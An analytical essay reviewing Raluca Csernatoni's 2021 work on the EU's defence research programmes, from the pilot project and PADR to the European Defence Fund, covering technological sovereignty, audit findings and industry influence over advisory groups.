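# Raluca Csernatoni on the EU's rise as a defence technological power

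## How the EU began paying for defence research, 2004–2020

Raluca Csernatoni is, as of June 2026, a fellow specialising in European security and defence at Carnegie Europe, the Brussels centre of the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In her article *The EU's Rise as a Defense Technological Power* (August 2021), she asked whether the European Union's many programmes add up to technological sovereignty, the ability to develop or reliably obtain critical technologies without exposure to outside pressure. In her working paper *The EU's Defense Ambitions* (December 2021), she traced how the EU came to fund defence research and criticised the weak democratic oversight of that research.

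Both texts rely on the history of a few small spending programmes that led up to the European Defence Fund (EDF), the EU programme for 2021–2027 that pays for joint defence research and development across member states.

### A treaty limit and a way round it

For most of its history, the EU spent nothing from its common budget on openly military research. The legal reason, according to Csernatoni, is that the treaties prohibit "expenditure arising from operations having military or defence implications". The deeper reason is political, as governments treat armies and the companies that supply them as part of national sovereignty. The EU therefore handled defence intergovernmentally, meaning that member states' governments decided together without handing over their powers. In other areas the EU often works supranationally, meaning that institutions with their own powers make the decisions.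 The main one is the European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes laws and runs EU spending programmes. Even the European Defence Agency (EDA), which governments set up in 2004 to help them improve their military equipment, belongs to them and not to the Commission.

The EU can get round the clause because it covers only operations, such as flying troops to a crisis, and a grant to a company to develop a better sensor is not an operation. *The Preparatory action on defence research* (2023), by the EU's external auditor, the European Court of Auditors, lists the articles that the EU relies on instead: Article 173 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the legal basis for industrial policy, and Article 179, on strengthening Europe's scientific and technological base. In law, then, a defence research grant is support for an industry, even though that industry makes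 weapons. Csernatoni notes that the Commission takes this view even of the EDF, which it regards as a research and industrial programme and not as a defence policy.

Officials call that industry the European defence technological and industrial base. It consists of the companies and research bodies in Europe that design and make military equipment. One argument for supporting it was financial. Governments regularly use an exception in EU procurement law to protect their own suppliers, and several countries end up paying to develop much the same thing. Csernatoni cites estimates of the cost ranging from €26 billion to €130 billion, too wide a range to establish much more than that the cost is large. The other argument was strategic autonomy, the EU's ability to decide and act on security without depending on outside powers.

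The EU can pay for defence research but cannot own military equipment, and its common defence policy covers missions abroad, not the defence of Europe. The Court of Auditors points out that member states also disagree about which threats matter most. So people in Brussels choose research topics without an agreed purpose for the results, and they depend on national ministries to buy those results, though the ministries have no obligation to do so.

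### From security research to a pilot project

The EU began with research that was civilian, at least in name. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Commission became interested in research on terrorism, organised crime and border control. From 2004 to 2006 it ran a trial, the Preparatory Action for Security Research, to test whether such work belonged in the EU's general research programmes. The work continued in those programmes, first as the European Security Research Programme (2007–2013) and then as a strand of Horizon 2020 (2014–2020). Large arms companies took part through dual-use technology, such as drones, which has both civilian and military uses. Csernatoni calls the dual-use label a loophole and stresses how many seats those companies held on the groups that advised the Commission.

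Openly military research took longer to get EU funding. The Commission under President José Manuel Barroso rejected a plan by Catherine Ashton, then the EU's foreign policy chief, to fund it. Csernatoni gives two reasons. The 2014–2020 budget had no room for the plan after the financial crisis, so the money would have come out of civilian research. The Commission also worried that the plan would strengthen the EDA and weaken the Commission itself.

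In December 2013 the European Council, where the heads of state or government meet, called for a preparatory action on defence research. Nothing started immediately, and the European Parliament ended the stalemate by creating the Pilot Project on Defence Research in autumn 2014.

The pilot had about €1.4 million, which Csernatoni rightly calls symbolic. It paid for three projects: SPIDER, to show soldiers what is happening inside buildings during urban fighting; TRAWA, on standards for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft; and EuroSWARM, on a swarm of unmanned sensor platforms. The Commission delegated management to the EDA, which it had not wanted to strengthen. The budget was too small for anyone to learn much about drones, but the pilot could test whether defence research would run at all under EU budget rules.

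It hardly had time to test even that. The partners signed the grant agreements on 28 October 2016, and on 30 November the Commission announced a successor more than sixty times as large.

### The Preparatory Action on Defence Research

That successor was the Preparatory Action on Defence Research (PADR), with €90 million for 2017–2019. In EU budget law, a preparatory action is a temporary scheme through which the Commission prepares a proposal for something permanent. According to the Court of Auditors, PADR was meant to demonstrate and assess what EU support adds to defence research, encourage cooperation between countries and between companies, and prepare the research half of the EDF.

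The Commission kept overall charge and wrote the work programmes. The EDA published the calls for proposals, ran the evaluations, signed the grants and supervised 15 of the 18 projects. The Commission ran the other three itself to try out direct management. It also set up a committee of member states' representatives, which agreed the topics by consensus. This was officially called the "as-if" programme committee because PADR's rules did not require one, but the EDF's would.

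| Call year and budget | Topics | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, €25 million | Naval surveillance; soldier protection and equipment; technology forecasting | OCEAN2020; ACAMS II, GOSSRA and VESTLIFE; PYTHIA |
| 2018, €40 million | Trusted chips for military use; a high-power laser; technology forecasting | EXCEED; TALOS; SOLOMON |
| 2019, €25 million | Combined radar, communications and electronic warfare; future disruptive defence technologies; standards for unmanned systems | CROWN; eight projects, among them AIDED and ARTUS; INTERACT |

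OCEAN2020 was by far the largest project. It received about €35 million, which was two-fifths of all the project money and more than the whole budget for the year of its call. The auditors list its funding in two parts, €15.48 million and a later €20 million. This split probably explains why the three projects from the 2018 round add up to only about €19 million of that year's €40 million.

The Italian company Leonardo led the consortium of 43 partners, including navies and defence ministries, from 15 member states. They had to connect unmanned aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles to a fleet so that commanders could watch an area of sea and intercept ships in it. According to Csernatoni, the consortium was so large partly because the project was meant to prove that small countries could take part in joint defence work. The partners tested the system at sea in the Mediterranean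 and the Baltic, and the auditors accept the result as a proof of concept for a shared maritime operations centre.

The 2019 round introduced a category called "future disruptive defence technologies", meaning those that planners expect to change or replace existing defence products and concepts. The Commission held an open call in this category, "Challenging the future", in which applicants chose their own subject. It received 52 proposals and funded three, on adaptive camouflage surfaces, brain-inspired hardware for processing radio signals, and encryption for AI. It funded five more projects, at €1.5 million each, through calls on fixed topics. Among these were AIDED, which uses AI to detect hidden explosives such as roadside bombs and landmines, and ARTUS, a demonstrator for a small swarm of autonomous ground vehicles that support infantry platoons over rough terrain. The other three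 covered a railgun, quantum communication and navigation without satellites. The eight projects cost about €12 million, some 14 per cent of PADR's project money.

Csernatoni thought it unclear what the Commission meant by the phrase and whether the selected projects fully fitted it. ARTUS supports her doubts. At almost the same time, another EU programme was putting up to €30.6 million into iMUGS, a modular ground robot system at the development stage, so robots of this general kind can hardly have counted as a distant prospect. The railgun and the quantum project fit the phrase better.

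However, two of the seven projects on her list, CROWN and INTERACT, came from other calls that never carried the label. The list also omits the three projects from the open call, which were the most exploratory because the rules limited applicants to an experimental proof of concept. She drew partly on an EDA factsheet, and the EDA did not manage those three, which may explain the omission. She also does not mention a weakness of the open call. The Commission wanted it to bring in newcomers, and six of the twelve participants were new, but one large company took part in all three projects and in seven other PADR projects.

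### The development programme and its direct awards

PADR covered only research. In July 2018, the EU adopted the European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP) to test the other half of the future fund, which would turn research results into products. The Commission managed EDIDP directly, with a budget of €500 million for 2019–2020, more than five times PADR's. The programme shared the cost of joint development with its participants. The 2019 calls had €200.5 million and the 2020 calls had €162.5 million.

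The Commission awarded the remaining €137 million without competition. Airbus, Dassault and Leonardo received €100 million for the Eurodrone, a large surveillance drone that can fly for long periods, and Thales, Leonardo and Indra received €37 million for ESSOR, a secure military radio. The intergovernmental procurement organisation OCCAR manages both projects. More than a quarter of the programme therefore tested whether the EU could help fund big arms projects that governments and companies had already settled on.

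Csernatoni warned that the direct awards could set a dangerous precedent. She reports that Italy feared EU money would go only to Franco-German groups, and that smaller states feared they would get nothing. These two awards don't support Italy's concern well, since Leonardo has a share in both. The smaller states had a better argument, because all five companies have their main business in France, Germany, Italy or Spain. According to Csernatoni, the Commission chose by efficiency and had no political rule for spreading the money around, and only such a rule would have protected the smaller states.

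The EDIDP trial also came to an end. On 30 June 2021 the Commission announced that it had chosen 26 further EDIDP projects, worth more than €158 million. That day it also launched the first EDF calls, worth €1.2 billion.

### What the auditors found

The Court of Auditors examined whether PADR had prepared the EU for this jump in spending. Its staff analysed in detail 12 of the 18 projects, which accounted for more than 87 per cent of the project funding. They also interviewed Commission and EDA officials, visited five member states and sent surveys. Every project coordinator answered, as did 62 per cent of a sample of 34 participants. Only 14 member states replied, so the survey provides less evidence of what governments thought.

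The main finding is that only two PADR projects had ended when the first EDF calls opened in June 2021, and more than half had barely begun or had not begun. One of the two, the forecasting project PYTHIA, had closed without meeting all its objectives. By the end of 2022, four of the 12 analysed projects were complete and six had received extensions. The end date of the chip project, EXCEED, slipped from January 2022 to April 2025. Getting from a call to a signed grant took a year and a half on average, and thirty months in one case, largely because companies needed security clearances for their sites and grant agreements went through many drafts. The pandemic then slowed work on the projects.

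Competition was also limited. Two of the nine calls attracted only one consortium each. Thirty-one organisations accounted for almost half of all participations, and more than four-fifths of the coordinators had worked with members of their consortium before.

The auditors concluded that the Commission had learned some lessons but that lack of time and modest results limited PADR's value as a testing ground. Science|Business, in *Not ready for war* (2023), wrote that the programme "did not fulfil its purpose", which is harsher than the audit. The Commission did apply lessons about procedure to the EDF. It kept open calls and lump-sum grants, and dropped forecasting projects and the laborious two-stage evaluation.

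The auditors record the Commission's replies on several points. The Commission saw a built-in tension between competition and letting defence ministries pick the priority topics, since few companies may then be able to bid. It maintained that it had used the EU's newer tools for setting military priorities when it drew up the EDF's yearly programmes, but the five ministries the auditors visited thought it had used them only to a limited extent. The sharpest disagreement was over who should manage the money. All five ministries and all the coordinators spoke well of the EDA's management, yet the EDF made management by the Commission the rule. The Commission replied that direct management fits the yearly budget cycle, which Parliament prefers for scrutiny. That may be so, but the choice also recalls the older rivalry with the EDA that Csernatoni describes.

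None of these replies answers the finding on timing. The Commission's best defence on this point comes from the auditors themselves, who noted that politicians had already decided the EDF would start in 2021, which left the Commission little flexibility.

In her August article, Csernatoni calls PADR a "test case", paid for straight from the EU budget and designed to demonstrate the added value of EU-supported defence research. That accurately describes what the Commission intended, but the decision to create the EDF cannot have depended on the test. The Commission published its plan for the EDF on 7 June 2017, the day the first PADR calls came out, and proposed the EDF regulation in June 2018, before it had opened the 2019 round. Two of the ministries the auditors visited saw PADR as a trial of procedures, and "test case" is accurate in that sense. In December, Csernatoni writes more carefully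 that the scheme "was framed as" a demonstration of added value.

A fairer trial of PADR would have taken much longer than Brussels was willing to wait, because defence research can take twenty years or more to reach the armed forces. Some of PADR's better results came late. GOSSRA, a €1.5 million project on a common design for soldiers' electronic equipment, led to a NATO standardisation recommendation in May 2022, a year after the EDF regulation appeared.

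## The August 2021 article on technological sovereignty and the defence fund

Csernatoni published the August article six weeks after the Commission opened the EDF's first calls. She had no results to judge yet, so she worked from budgets, rules and the language officials used to justify them.

### From military autonomy to technological sovereignty

In Csernatoni's account, strategic autonomy began as a fairly modest military idea with roots in French strategic thinking. From the 1990s it usually meant that the EU should be able to run limited crisis operations abroad, especially in its own neighbourhood, without relying on the United States or NATO. The EU's Global Strategy, a foreign policy document from June 2016, made the term prominent. By then, EU institutions and governments had long been discussing the defence industry that such independence would require.

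Ursula von der Leyen's Commission, which took office in December 2019 and called itself geopolitical, applied the same reasoning to data, space, energy and digital technology. Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, called strategic autonomy a "process of political survival" and wanted to extend its logic beyond defence. The pandemic strengthened the case by drawing attention to Europe's reliance on foreign supply chains.

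Csernatoni calls "technological sovereignty" a "conceptually ambiguous narrative", but in her view officials use such terms to build agreement across the EU and to give industrial and digital programmes a strategic purpose. She later told the Belgian Cybersecurity Coalition that the choice of the word "sovereignty" was remarkable because people associate it with states and their territory.

Mawdsley, in *How the Past and the Future shaped the European Defence Fund*, traces the wish for strategic autonomy back to the 1960s, in industrial and innovation policy as well as in defence. Europeans were therefore worried about technological dependence on the United States long before von der Leyen's officials borrowed a military term for it. Csernatoni herself says the concept is old, so Mawdsley's evidence casts doubt on the order of events she gives more than on her argument.

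### The four dimensions

Csernatoni sorts the EU's programmes into four dimensions. One is defence research and capability development, where the main instrument is the EDF. Another is civilian innovation and digitalisation, which includes the Digital Europe Programme's funding for supercomputing, AI and cybersecurity.

The dimension of infrastructure and security of supply includes the 5G toolbox of January 2020, a set of measures that help governments limit the risks from suppliers of mobile network equipment. Governments worried mainly about equipment from Chinese companies under state control. Csernatoni also includes semiconductors in this dimension, and warns that Europe will need years to develop cutting-edge chip design abilities.

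Her model for regulation is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. It is the standard example of the "Brussels effect", in which companies elsewhere adopt EU rules to keep selling in the EU.

This is a good overview, but most of the funding and law it covers is civilian, although the article's title refers to a "defense technological power". Csernatoni therefore has to explain how civilian strength becomes military strength. She first considers what the EDF can do by itself, then looks for an answer in the Commission's plans to combine civilian and defence programmes.

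### More power for the Commission, less money for the fund

Csernatoni calls the EDF an "important paradigm shift" because it strengthens the Commission in a field that governments had kept to themselves. The fund's legal basis, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), supports her view because the Commission decides who receives the money even in the exceptional cases where another body runs a project.

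The regulation also puts technological sovereignty into practice through rules on foreign ownership, which Csernatoni doesn't discuss. For example, a company in Italy with an American owner can receive EDF money only if the Italian government approves guarantees that the owner can't restrict the work, see sensitive information or gain control of the resulting intellectual property.

Governments still kept a good deal of power. Projects must fit military priorities that the member states have agreed on. The EU normally pays up to 20 per cent of the cost of a prototype, so companies and defence ministries have to cover the rest.

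Governments also strongly influenced the size of the fund. The Commission proposed €13 billion in June 2018. According to the European Parliament's *Proposal for a Regulation establishing the European Defence Fund*, Parliament and the governments settled in late 2020 on €7.953 billion, the amount that Charles Michel, then President of the European Council, had proposed that July.

| | Proposal, June 2018 | Final law, 2021 | Change |
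|---|---|---|---|
| Research | €4.1 billion | €2.651 billion | −35% |
| Development | €8.9 billion | €5.302 billion | −40% |
| Total | €13 billion | €7.953 billion | −39% |
| Share for disruptive technologies | 5%, or €650 million | 4–8%, or about €318–636 million | −2% to −51% |

Csernatoni offered two possible reasons for the cut. Some governments may have wanted a smaller EU budget overall, and others may have expected to pay more into the fund than they would get out of it. She thought the reduction left the fund's real potential "unclear".

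The EDF's final budget averages about €1.1 billion a year. The US Department of Defense asked Congress for $106.6 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation in the 2021 fiscal year, roughly eighty times as much at the exchange rate Csernatoni used. This comparison overstates the gap between Europe and the United States, because European governments also spend their own money. Simonet (2023), in *The technical limits of the EU*, puts the defence investment of EU member states at €52 billion in 2021, including equipment purchases. The EDF's yearly average is about 2 per cent of that. Simonet also reports that governments ran around 90 per cent of defence research and technology nationally before the war in Ukraine.

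So the paradigm shift is almost entirely in who makes the decisions rather than in how much Europe spends. Csernatoni is certain about the Commission's new role but doubtful about the fund's effect.

### The quota for disruptive technologies

Csernatoni also doubted that the EDF would support enough high-risk research. Its rules reserve between 4 and 8 per cent of the budget for disruptive technologies, or €45 million to €91 million a year. At the lower figure, the EU could pay for one project the size of OCEAN2020 each year and have about €10 million left. Even the upper figure provides slightly less over seven years than the Commission's original proposal, which reserved 5 per cent of a larger budget.

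Csernatoni mentions only the "up to 8 percent" and describes it as a pledge by the Commission. The 4 per cent is a legal minimum, so the Commission can't reduce this part of the fund below that share.

The share reserved for disruptive technologies may not be as small as Csernatoni suggests if it is measured against the research budget alone. The regulation lists disruptive technologies among that budget's aims, and if all the reserved money came from it, the share would be 12 to 24 per cent of EU-funded defence research. The figure for the trial programme, PADR, was about 14 per cent, so by this measure the permanent fund could devote a similar or larger share to such technologies. Csernatoni's argument is stronger on the absolute amount.

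A quota is also a poor measure of risk. Officials have to predict which technologies will cause radical change before the research has begun, and the regulation gives them wide discretion because it counts "enhanced" technologies as well as completely new ones. They could meet the quota with cautious projects under the right label, while riskier work under another heading wouldn't count. In 2024, lawmakers added €1.5 billion to the EDF, which raised the quota to about €378–756 million but didn't solve this problem.

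People also disagree about how much disruptive research Europe needs. *War economy vs European Silicon Valley* (2025) describes how visions of industrial rearmament and of new and disruptive technologies have competed in EU defence policy since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Someone who mainly wants more shells and air defence might find 4 per cent adequate. Csernatoni wrote before the invasion and more or less took the need for high-risk innovation for granted.

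### Moving technology between civilian and military programmes

Because the EDF has so little money, much depends on what it can draw from larger civilian programmes. Csernatoni thought that a quick start for the fund, together with links to these programmes, "might very well be what Europe needs". The European Commission had set out how to build such links in its *Action Plan on synergies between civil, defence and space industries* (February 2021).

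Officials nicknamed it the Three-Point Belt Plan, after the car seat belt that the Swedish engineer Nils Bohlin designed with fighter pilots' harnesses in mind. The seat belt is a spin-off, a civilian product that grew out of military work. The Commission also wanted more spin-ins, in which defence projects take up civilian technology. Start-ups and small companies were increasingly driving innovation in fields useful to armies, such as AI and robotics, but few took part in the defence market.

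One of the plan's 11 actions was to set up an Observatory of Critical Technologies inside the Commission. Every two years its staff would write a classified report on important technologies, their supply chains and Europe's dependence on others for them. The Commission would use these reports to draw up technology roadmaps with milestones and a final aim, and might then launch large "flagship" projects. It started with three flagships, on drones, secure satellite communications and space traffic management.

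Csernatoni counts eight uses of "technological sovereignty" and thirty-one of "synergies" in the plan's seventeen pages. She sees the plan as a step towards a more comprehensive approach but calls coordination "the real challenge". The Commission would have to connect the EDF with Horizon Europe (the EU's general research programme), the Digital Europe Programme, the space programme and several investment schemes. The civil, defence and space industries also have different research cultures and are unevenly spread across Europe.

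The funding rules make this awkward in practice. The Commission's plan describes Horizon Europe as funding work that focuses exclusively on civil applications, while EDF research must focus exclusively on defence. A company that has developed a sensor with Horizon money can't adapt it for a warship under the same grant. It normally has to win a second competition, as part of a consortium from at least three countries and under stricter rules on ownership and secrecy. The Commission expected civilian spin-offs from defence research only in the medium to long term, once armed forces no longer needed to protect the technology.

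The EESC (2021), an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and other civil society groups, shared Csernatoni's concern. It asked the Commission to replace ad hoc coordination with joint planning across programmes and to have the observatory develop a single set of technology categories for all sectors.

The 2021 plan covered only EU programmes. The following year, the Commission extended the effort to national programmes with a roadmap, according to IRIS (2022), a French research institute. That was a sensible correction, since governments buy the weapons and their purchases are badly fragmented. Simonet cites a count from 2017 in which European countries operated 16 types of main battle tank and assault gun, compared with two in the United States.

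The European Commission reports on its *Action Plan* page that officials moved two of the actions into a new Defence Innovation Scheme and that three long-term actions "have advanced considerably". This is the Commission's own account, and it describes actions under way. Answering Csernatoni's doubt would require a list of technologies that have moved from one sector to the other.

### Producing AI as well as regulating it

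On AI, Csernatoni argues that the EU must become "a source of cutting-edge technology, not just regulation". She sees investment both as a separate goal and as a condition for leadership in setting rules. The article doesn't explain why, but presumably other countries pay more attention to a rule-maker whose companies also build the technology.

The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, four months before the article. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring, and put strict duties on high-risk uses such as remote biometric identification. The Commission hoped these rules would help shape global ones. Csernatoni thought such expectations "should be tempered", because regulating technology had become part of great-power rivalry. She suggested that the Act's influence abroad might depend on talks with the United States in the newly announced EU-US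 Trade and Technology Council.

Csernatoni's later work makes the same argument. *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a "notable gap" between Europe's ambition and its achievement. In December 2024, after Donald Trump's re-election, she called for targeted investment and responsible innovation, and wrote that Brussels had to choose between technological sovereignty and continued dependence. She put the choice more starkly than in 2021, when she wrote of the EU gradually becoming more sovereign.

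The AI Act doesn't cover military AI, a fact that matters for the August article's argument but that the article omits. Article 2(3) of the 2021 draft excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The final law of 2024 widened the exclusion to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. Lawmakers based this on the treaties, which leave national security to the member states and put defence policy under separate rules.

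The exclusion weakens the link between regulation and defence in Csernatoni's scheme. The EU's main AI law doesn't apply to AI that only armed forces will use, even if the EDF pays for it. The fund has some limits of its own; for instance, according to the European Parliament, it can't finance lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. But that condition applies only to EU money and doesn't stop a government from buying such a weapon with national funds.

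The exclusion also complicates spin-ins and spin-offs. If a company sells image-recognition software for a civilian use that the AI Act regulates, a version it supplies solely to armies still falls outside the Act, even if the code is identical. If police later use a military surveillance system, the Act applies to that use. The Commission wrote its plan for moving technology between the civilian and defence sectors two months before it proposed the exclusion.

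### Telling success from failure

In the August article, Csernatoni describes technological sovereignty as an attempt to avoid dependence and coercion in critical sectors, but she doesn't say how to tell whether the EU has achieved it. Nor does she say how the four dimensions weigh against each other, so an EU with the world's most influential AI law but no advanced chips of its own might or might not count as sovereign. She concludes that the EU "might well become more technologically sovereign in the decades to come" if it can streamline its programmes and limit the harms of new technology, a claim that would be hard to prove wrong.

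Csernatoni's evidence about the EDF concerns its funding rather than its results. A €13 billion budget would have made success more likely, but the EU could still have spent it on duplicate projects that no ministry wanted.

A year later, Csernatoni (2022) addressed this vagueness directly in *The EU's hegemonic imaginaries*. She treats "strategic autonomy" and "technological sovereignty" as floating signifiers, a term from political theory for words with no settled meaning that different groups try to define in their own way. She argues that such words bring the urgency of national security into more ordinary fields such as digital policy, which creates openings for EU action. Simonet notes that France stresses buying European weapons, while Poland, Sweden and the Netherlands want to keep close industrial ties with the United States. The vagueness probably helps, because all four can support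 "sovereignty" as long as nobody defines it too closely.

This explains the term's success better than the 2021 article did. It also makes the original question harder to answer, because officials who can keep redefining sovereignty never have to admit they have failed to achieve it.

Bellanova, Carrapico and Duez (2022), in *Digital/sovereignty and European security integration*, treat sovereignty as a claim that has real consequences but is never absolute or undisputed, so they would not expect anyone to achieve it fully. They point out that even Max Weber defined the state as a community that *claims* a monopoly on legitimate force. They would rather study what officials do in the name of the claim, such as building databases and other infrastructure. This is good advice for political scientists, but a defence minister still needs to know whether Europe could keep making a drone if a foreign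 supplier stopped delivering parts.

A more practical definition was available when Csernatoni wrote. König, in *Vehicles of Sovereignty*, quotes a 2020 report from the German research institute Fraunhofer. It defines technological sovereignty as the ability to provide the technologies one considers critical, either by developing them or by sourcing them elsewhere "without one-sided structural dependency". This can be tested for each technology by checking whether European companies can make it and, if they can't, whether Europe could get it from someone else when its usual supplier refuses. The definition therefore allows for imports. Edler, Blind and colleagues (2023), in *Technology sovereignty as an emerging frame for innovation policy*, likewise reject near autarky because of the cost of duplicating everything at home, though they criticise those who ignore the risks of collaboration.

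The European Commission's action plan listed 22 groups of critical technologies, from quantum technologies to energy storage, and defined critical technologies partly by their contribution to technological sovereignty, which is circular. Under the plan, the observatory's staff were to examine the "desired level of EU control" over these technologies, as well as existing gaps and dependencies. Anyone with both sets of findings could judge how far the EU still had to go, but the Commission planned to put them in classified reports, which outside researchers like Csernatoni could not read.

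## The December 2021 paper on who sets the EU's defence research agenda

Csernatoni asked in August 2021 what the EU's defence technology programmes could achieve, and in December she turned to who had shaped them. According to her, the Commission, arms companies and groups of experts had together built a "European defence technological and industrial complex" over which parliaments and the public had hardly any control.

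### What Csernatoni means by a complex

The name plays on "military-industrial complex", the phrase US President Dwight Eisenhower made famous in 1961 for the close ties between armed forces and arms makers. Csernatoni says she uses the idea polemically. A national complex has a fairly simple core of a government, its armed forces and the companies that sell to them. The EU has no army, so the network she describes has a different membership, which includes EU institutions and agencies, national authorities, lobby groups and independent experts as well as companies. Its members also compete. Companies that share an EU grant remain commercial rivals, and the Commission and the EDA both want to run defence research.

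This definition of the complex is hard to test because it includes almost everyone who works on EU defence policy, even people who want opposite things. Csernatoni concedes that large states have gained more than small ones and that companies have national loyalties. She is therefore claiming that members of the complex habitually work together, not that they conspire.

Csernatoni uses official documents, expert reports and earlier scholarship to trace the history of who sat on which body and how officials justified each new programme. She says she gives less attention to member states and their armed forces. This affects her conclusions, because governments have a vote on how the EU spends its defence research money.

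### The advisory groups

In 2003 the Commission set up the Group of Personalities on Security Research to propose principles and priorities for an EU security research programme. Two commissioners, Philippe Busquin and Erkki Liikanen, chaired it. The group included company chairmen and chief executives, members of the European Parliament, heads of research institutes and defence ministry officials. In their 2004 report, *Research for a Secure Europe*, they argued that the programme should span civil and defence research. They also recommended another advisory body, which the Commission created the following year.

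The Commission used the same method for openly military research. The Group of Personalities on Defence Research began work in March 2015 under Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the commissioner for industry. The group argued for an EU-funded defence research programme in its February 2016 report. Csernatoni writes that the report had a "strong impact" on priorities, including the launch of PADR.

| Body | Task | Defence industry members she names |
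|---|---|---|
| Group of Personalities on Security Research, 2003 | Principles for an EU security research programme | BAE Systems, Diehl, EADS (now Airbus), Finmeccanica (now Leonardo), Indra, Thales |
| European Security Research Advisory Board, 2005 | Research priorities for 2007–2013 | Diehl, EADS, Finmeccanica, Sagem Défense Sécurité, Thales |
| Group of Personalities on Defence Research, 2015 | The case for EU-funded defence research | Airbus, BAE Systems, Finmeccanica, Indra, MBDA, Saab, and the industry association ASD |

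The companies now called Airbus and Leonardo had seats on all three. Some people also moved between the two sides. Burkard Schmitt drafted the 2004 report while working at the EU's institute for security studies. By the time Csernatoni wrote, he was defence and security director at ASD, which lobbies for the aerospace and defence industries.

Her other main example is the Kangaroo Group, an association that MEPs founded in 1979 to campaign for free movement across Europe's borders. It brings MEPs together with officials, academics and businesses, including the defence companies Airbus, MBDA and Safran. Csernatoni counts it among the groups that the defence industry dominates. That seems too strong, because she names only those three defence companies and the association also works on the single market and the stability of the euro.

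The careers of the Kangaroo Group's leading members are better evidence. Karl von Wogau, one of its founders, chaired Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence and was prominent in the 2003 group. Michael Gahler later chaired the same subcommittee and led Parliament's push for the Pilot Project on Defence Research, doing more than any other MEP to get the first EU defence research money into the budget. He also sat on the 2015 group and was president of the Kangaroo Group when Csernatoni wrote, so he belonged to two of the bodies where arms companies met policymakers.

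### Drones and the dual-use loophole

Drones are Csernatoni's main example of how civilian research funding could support military technology. Suppose a consortium applies for an EU grant to develop a drone that watches a coastline for smugglers. The project qualifies because border control is a civilian task. The drone needs long endurance, good sensors and a way to avoid other aircraft, and an army wants much the same from a surveillance drone. When the project ends, the companies can use what they have learned in a military model. This does not break the rule against funding defence projects, because the rule depends on the purpose of the research, not on every possible use of its results.

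The Commission saw the appeal of dual-use research long before it could fund defence openly. In 1996 it wrote that arms makers increasingly relied on civilian technology and should organise research around dual-use products. Csernatoni cites earlier scholarship that describes dual-use funding as an "unofficial secret" within the Commission's research department.

By November 2013, ministers were openly asking the Commission to "maximise cross-fertilisation" between civilian research and the EDA's programmes, and they named drones as a starting point. An advisory group for Horizon 2020 then identified "migratory pressures" at the borders as a priority and said this required more money for dual-use surveillance drones. The European Organisation for Security, a lobby group whose members included Airbus, Thales and Finmeccanica, was also pressing for more spending on border security. Consortia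 led by large arms companies received some of the money.

The openly military programmes funded work on the same technical problems. After the Pilot Project's TRAWA study on avoiding other aircraft, the EDIDP awarded up to €21.2 million to EUDAAS, a project to let large military drones fly safely among other air traffic. Saab led it, with Diehl, Indra, Leonardo, Safran and Thales among its partners.

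Csernatoni shows that arms companies received civilian research money for drones and that the EU later paid many of the same companies for military drone work. She doesn't trace any single result from a civilian grant to a military aircraft, which would be the most direct proof. "Loophole" is a slightly misleading word for the later years, since ministers had asked for the practice in published conclusions. Her complaint that hardly anyone outside the field debated it is more convincing.

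She also cites a 2014 study that Didier Bigo and three colleagues wrote for the European Parliament. They found that the 2007–2013 security research programme had mainly been at the "service of industry rather than society", and that the expert groups and high-level dialogues largely bypassed everyone else. The study is useful support because Parliament commissioned it and the 2003 and 2005 groups had helped to design the programme. But it covers only civilian security research, so it can't show that the later defence programmes had the same fault.

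### The changes she wanted

Csernatoni wanted the European Parliament and national parliaments to play a larger part in evaluating the programmes and reporting on them. She noted that both lack in-house expertise on military technology, especially disruptive technology, and argued that MEPs need the resources to acquire it and should show more interest in using it. She also wanted civil society organisations and citizens to help decide how ambitious the EU should be in defence.

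The paper does not argue against EU defence research. Csernatoni writes that her questions are not meant to discourage debate about a more capable EU, and she hopes that deeper defence integration will give the European project new life. Carnegie Europe's announcement of the paper's launch event, *How the EU Can Become a Global Defense Actor* (2021), credits the network with making the EU a stronger global player before it turns to the lack of oversight. The speakers included a Commission official and Antonio Missiroli, who had drafted the 2016 report of the defence research group, so she was evidently willing to argue her case in front of the people it concerned.

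Her main remedy, more power for Parliament, has a difficulty that she doesn't address. The network formed partly in Parliament, and von Wogau and Gahler had chaired the subcommittee that would do much of the scrutinising. The remedy would bring decisions into the open, but it would not by itself put much distance between the decision-makers and the industry. That would also require rules on outside memberships, or at least a wider range of MEPs who follow defence.

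### From access to influence

A list of an advisory group's members shows who had access, but at least three explanations fit the same list. Companies may have persuaded the Commission to do something it would not otherwise have done. The Commission may have already wanted the programme and recruited companies as allies. Or its officials may simply have needed people who understood radar and missiles. Csernatoni leans towards the first explanation when she writes that the industry shaped the agenda, but she also describes the Commission as searching for allies, which fits the second.

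The third also has some support. Haroche (2018), in *The European Defence Fund*, quotes an official as saying of the Commission's small defence staff, "We cannot manage €1 billion with 15 guys."

Later grants don't settle the matter. Four of the six companies that Csernatoni names as members of the 2015 group (Leonardo, Indra, Saab and MBDA) took part in OCEAN2020, PADR's largest project, but other European companies would have struggled to connect drones to a naval fleet without them. The big companies would probably have won a large share of the money under any selection system. Csernatoni points out that short deadlines and complicated rules also favour companies with established partners, whether or not they lobby.

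The timing is better evidence that access was not enough. Arms companies had seats from 2003, yet the EU paid for no openly military research for more than a decade, and the Barroso Commission turned down Catherine Ashton's plan to fund it.

But the refusal was less firm than Csernatoni suggests. She dates it to 2010–2015, but Haroche shows that the Commission itself raised the possibility of a preparatory action in July 2013, while Barroso was still president. A task force under Michel Barnier, the commissioner for the internal market, had prepared the text. The European Council approved the idea in December 2013, more than a year before the 2015 group began work. So the group can't have originated PADR, although it may well have influenced its content. Csernatoni doesn't compare the group's recommendations with the later calls for proposals, which would be necessary to show that influence.

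Haroche interviewed 23 people, including officials, MEPs and industry representatives, and on their evidence the EDF itself came from the top of the Commission. In the summer of 2016, commissioners were looking for ideas for President Jean-Claude Juncker's annual speech to Parliament, and Bieńkowska's office suggested a defence fund. Juncker took up the idea on the advice of Barnier, by then his special adviser, who said France would back it. Even members of the Commission's defence task force were surprised and had to add the fund to their action plan at the last minute.

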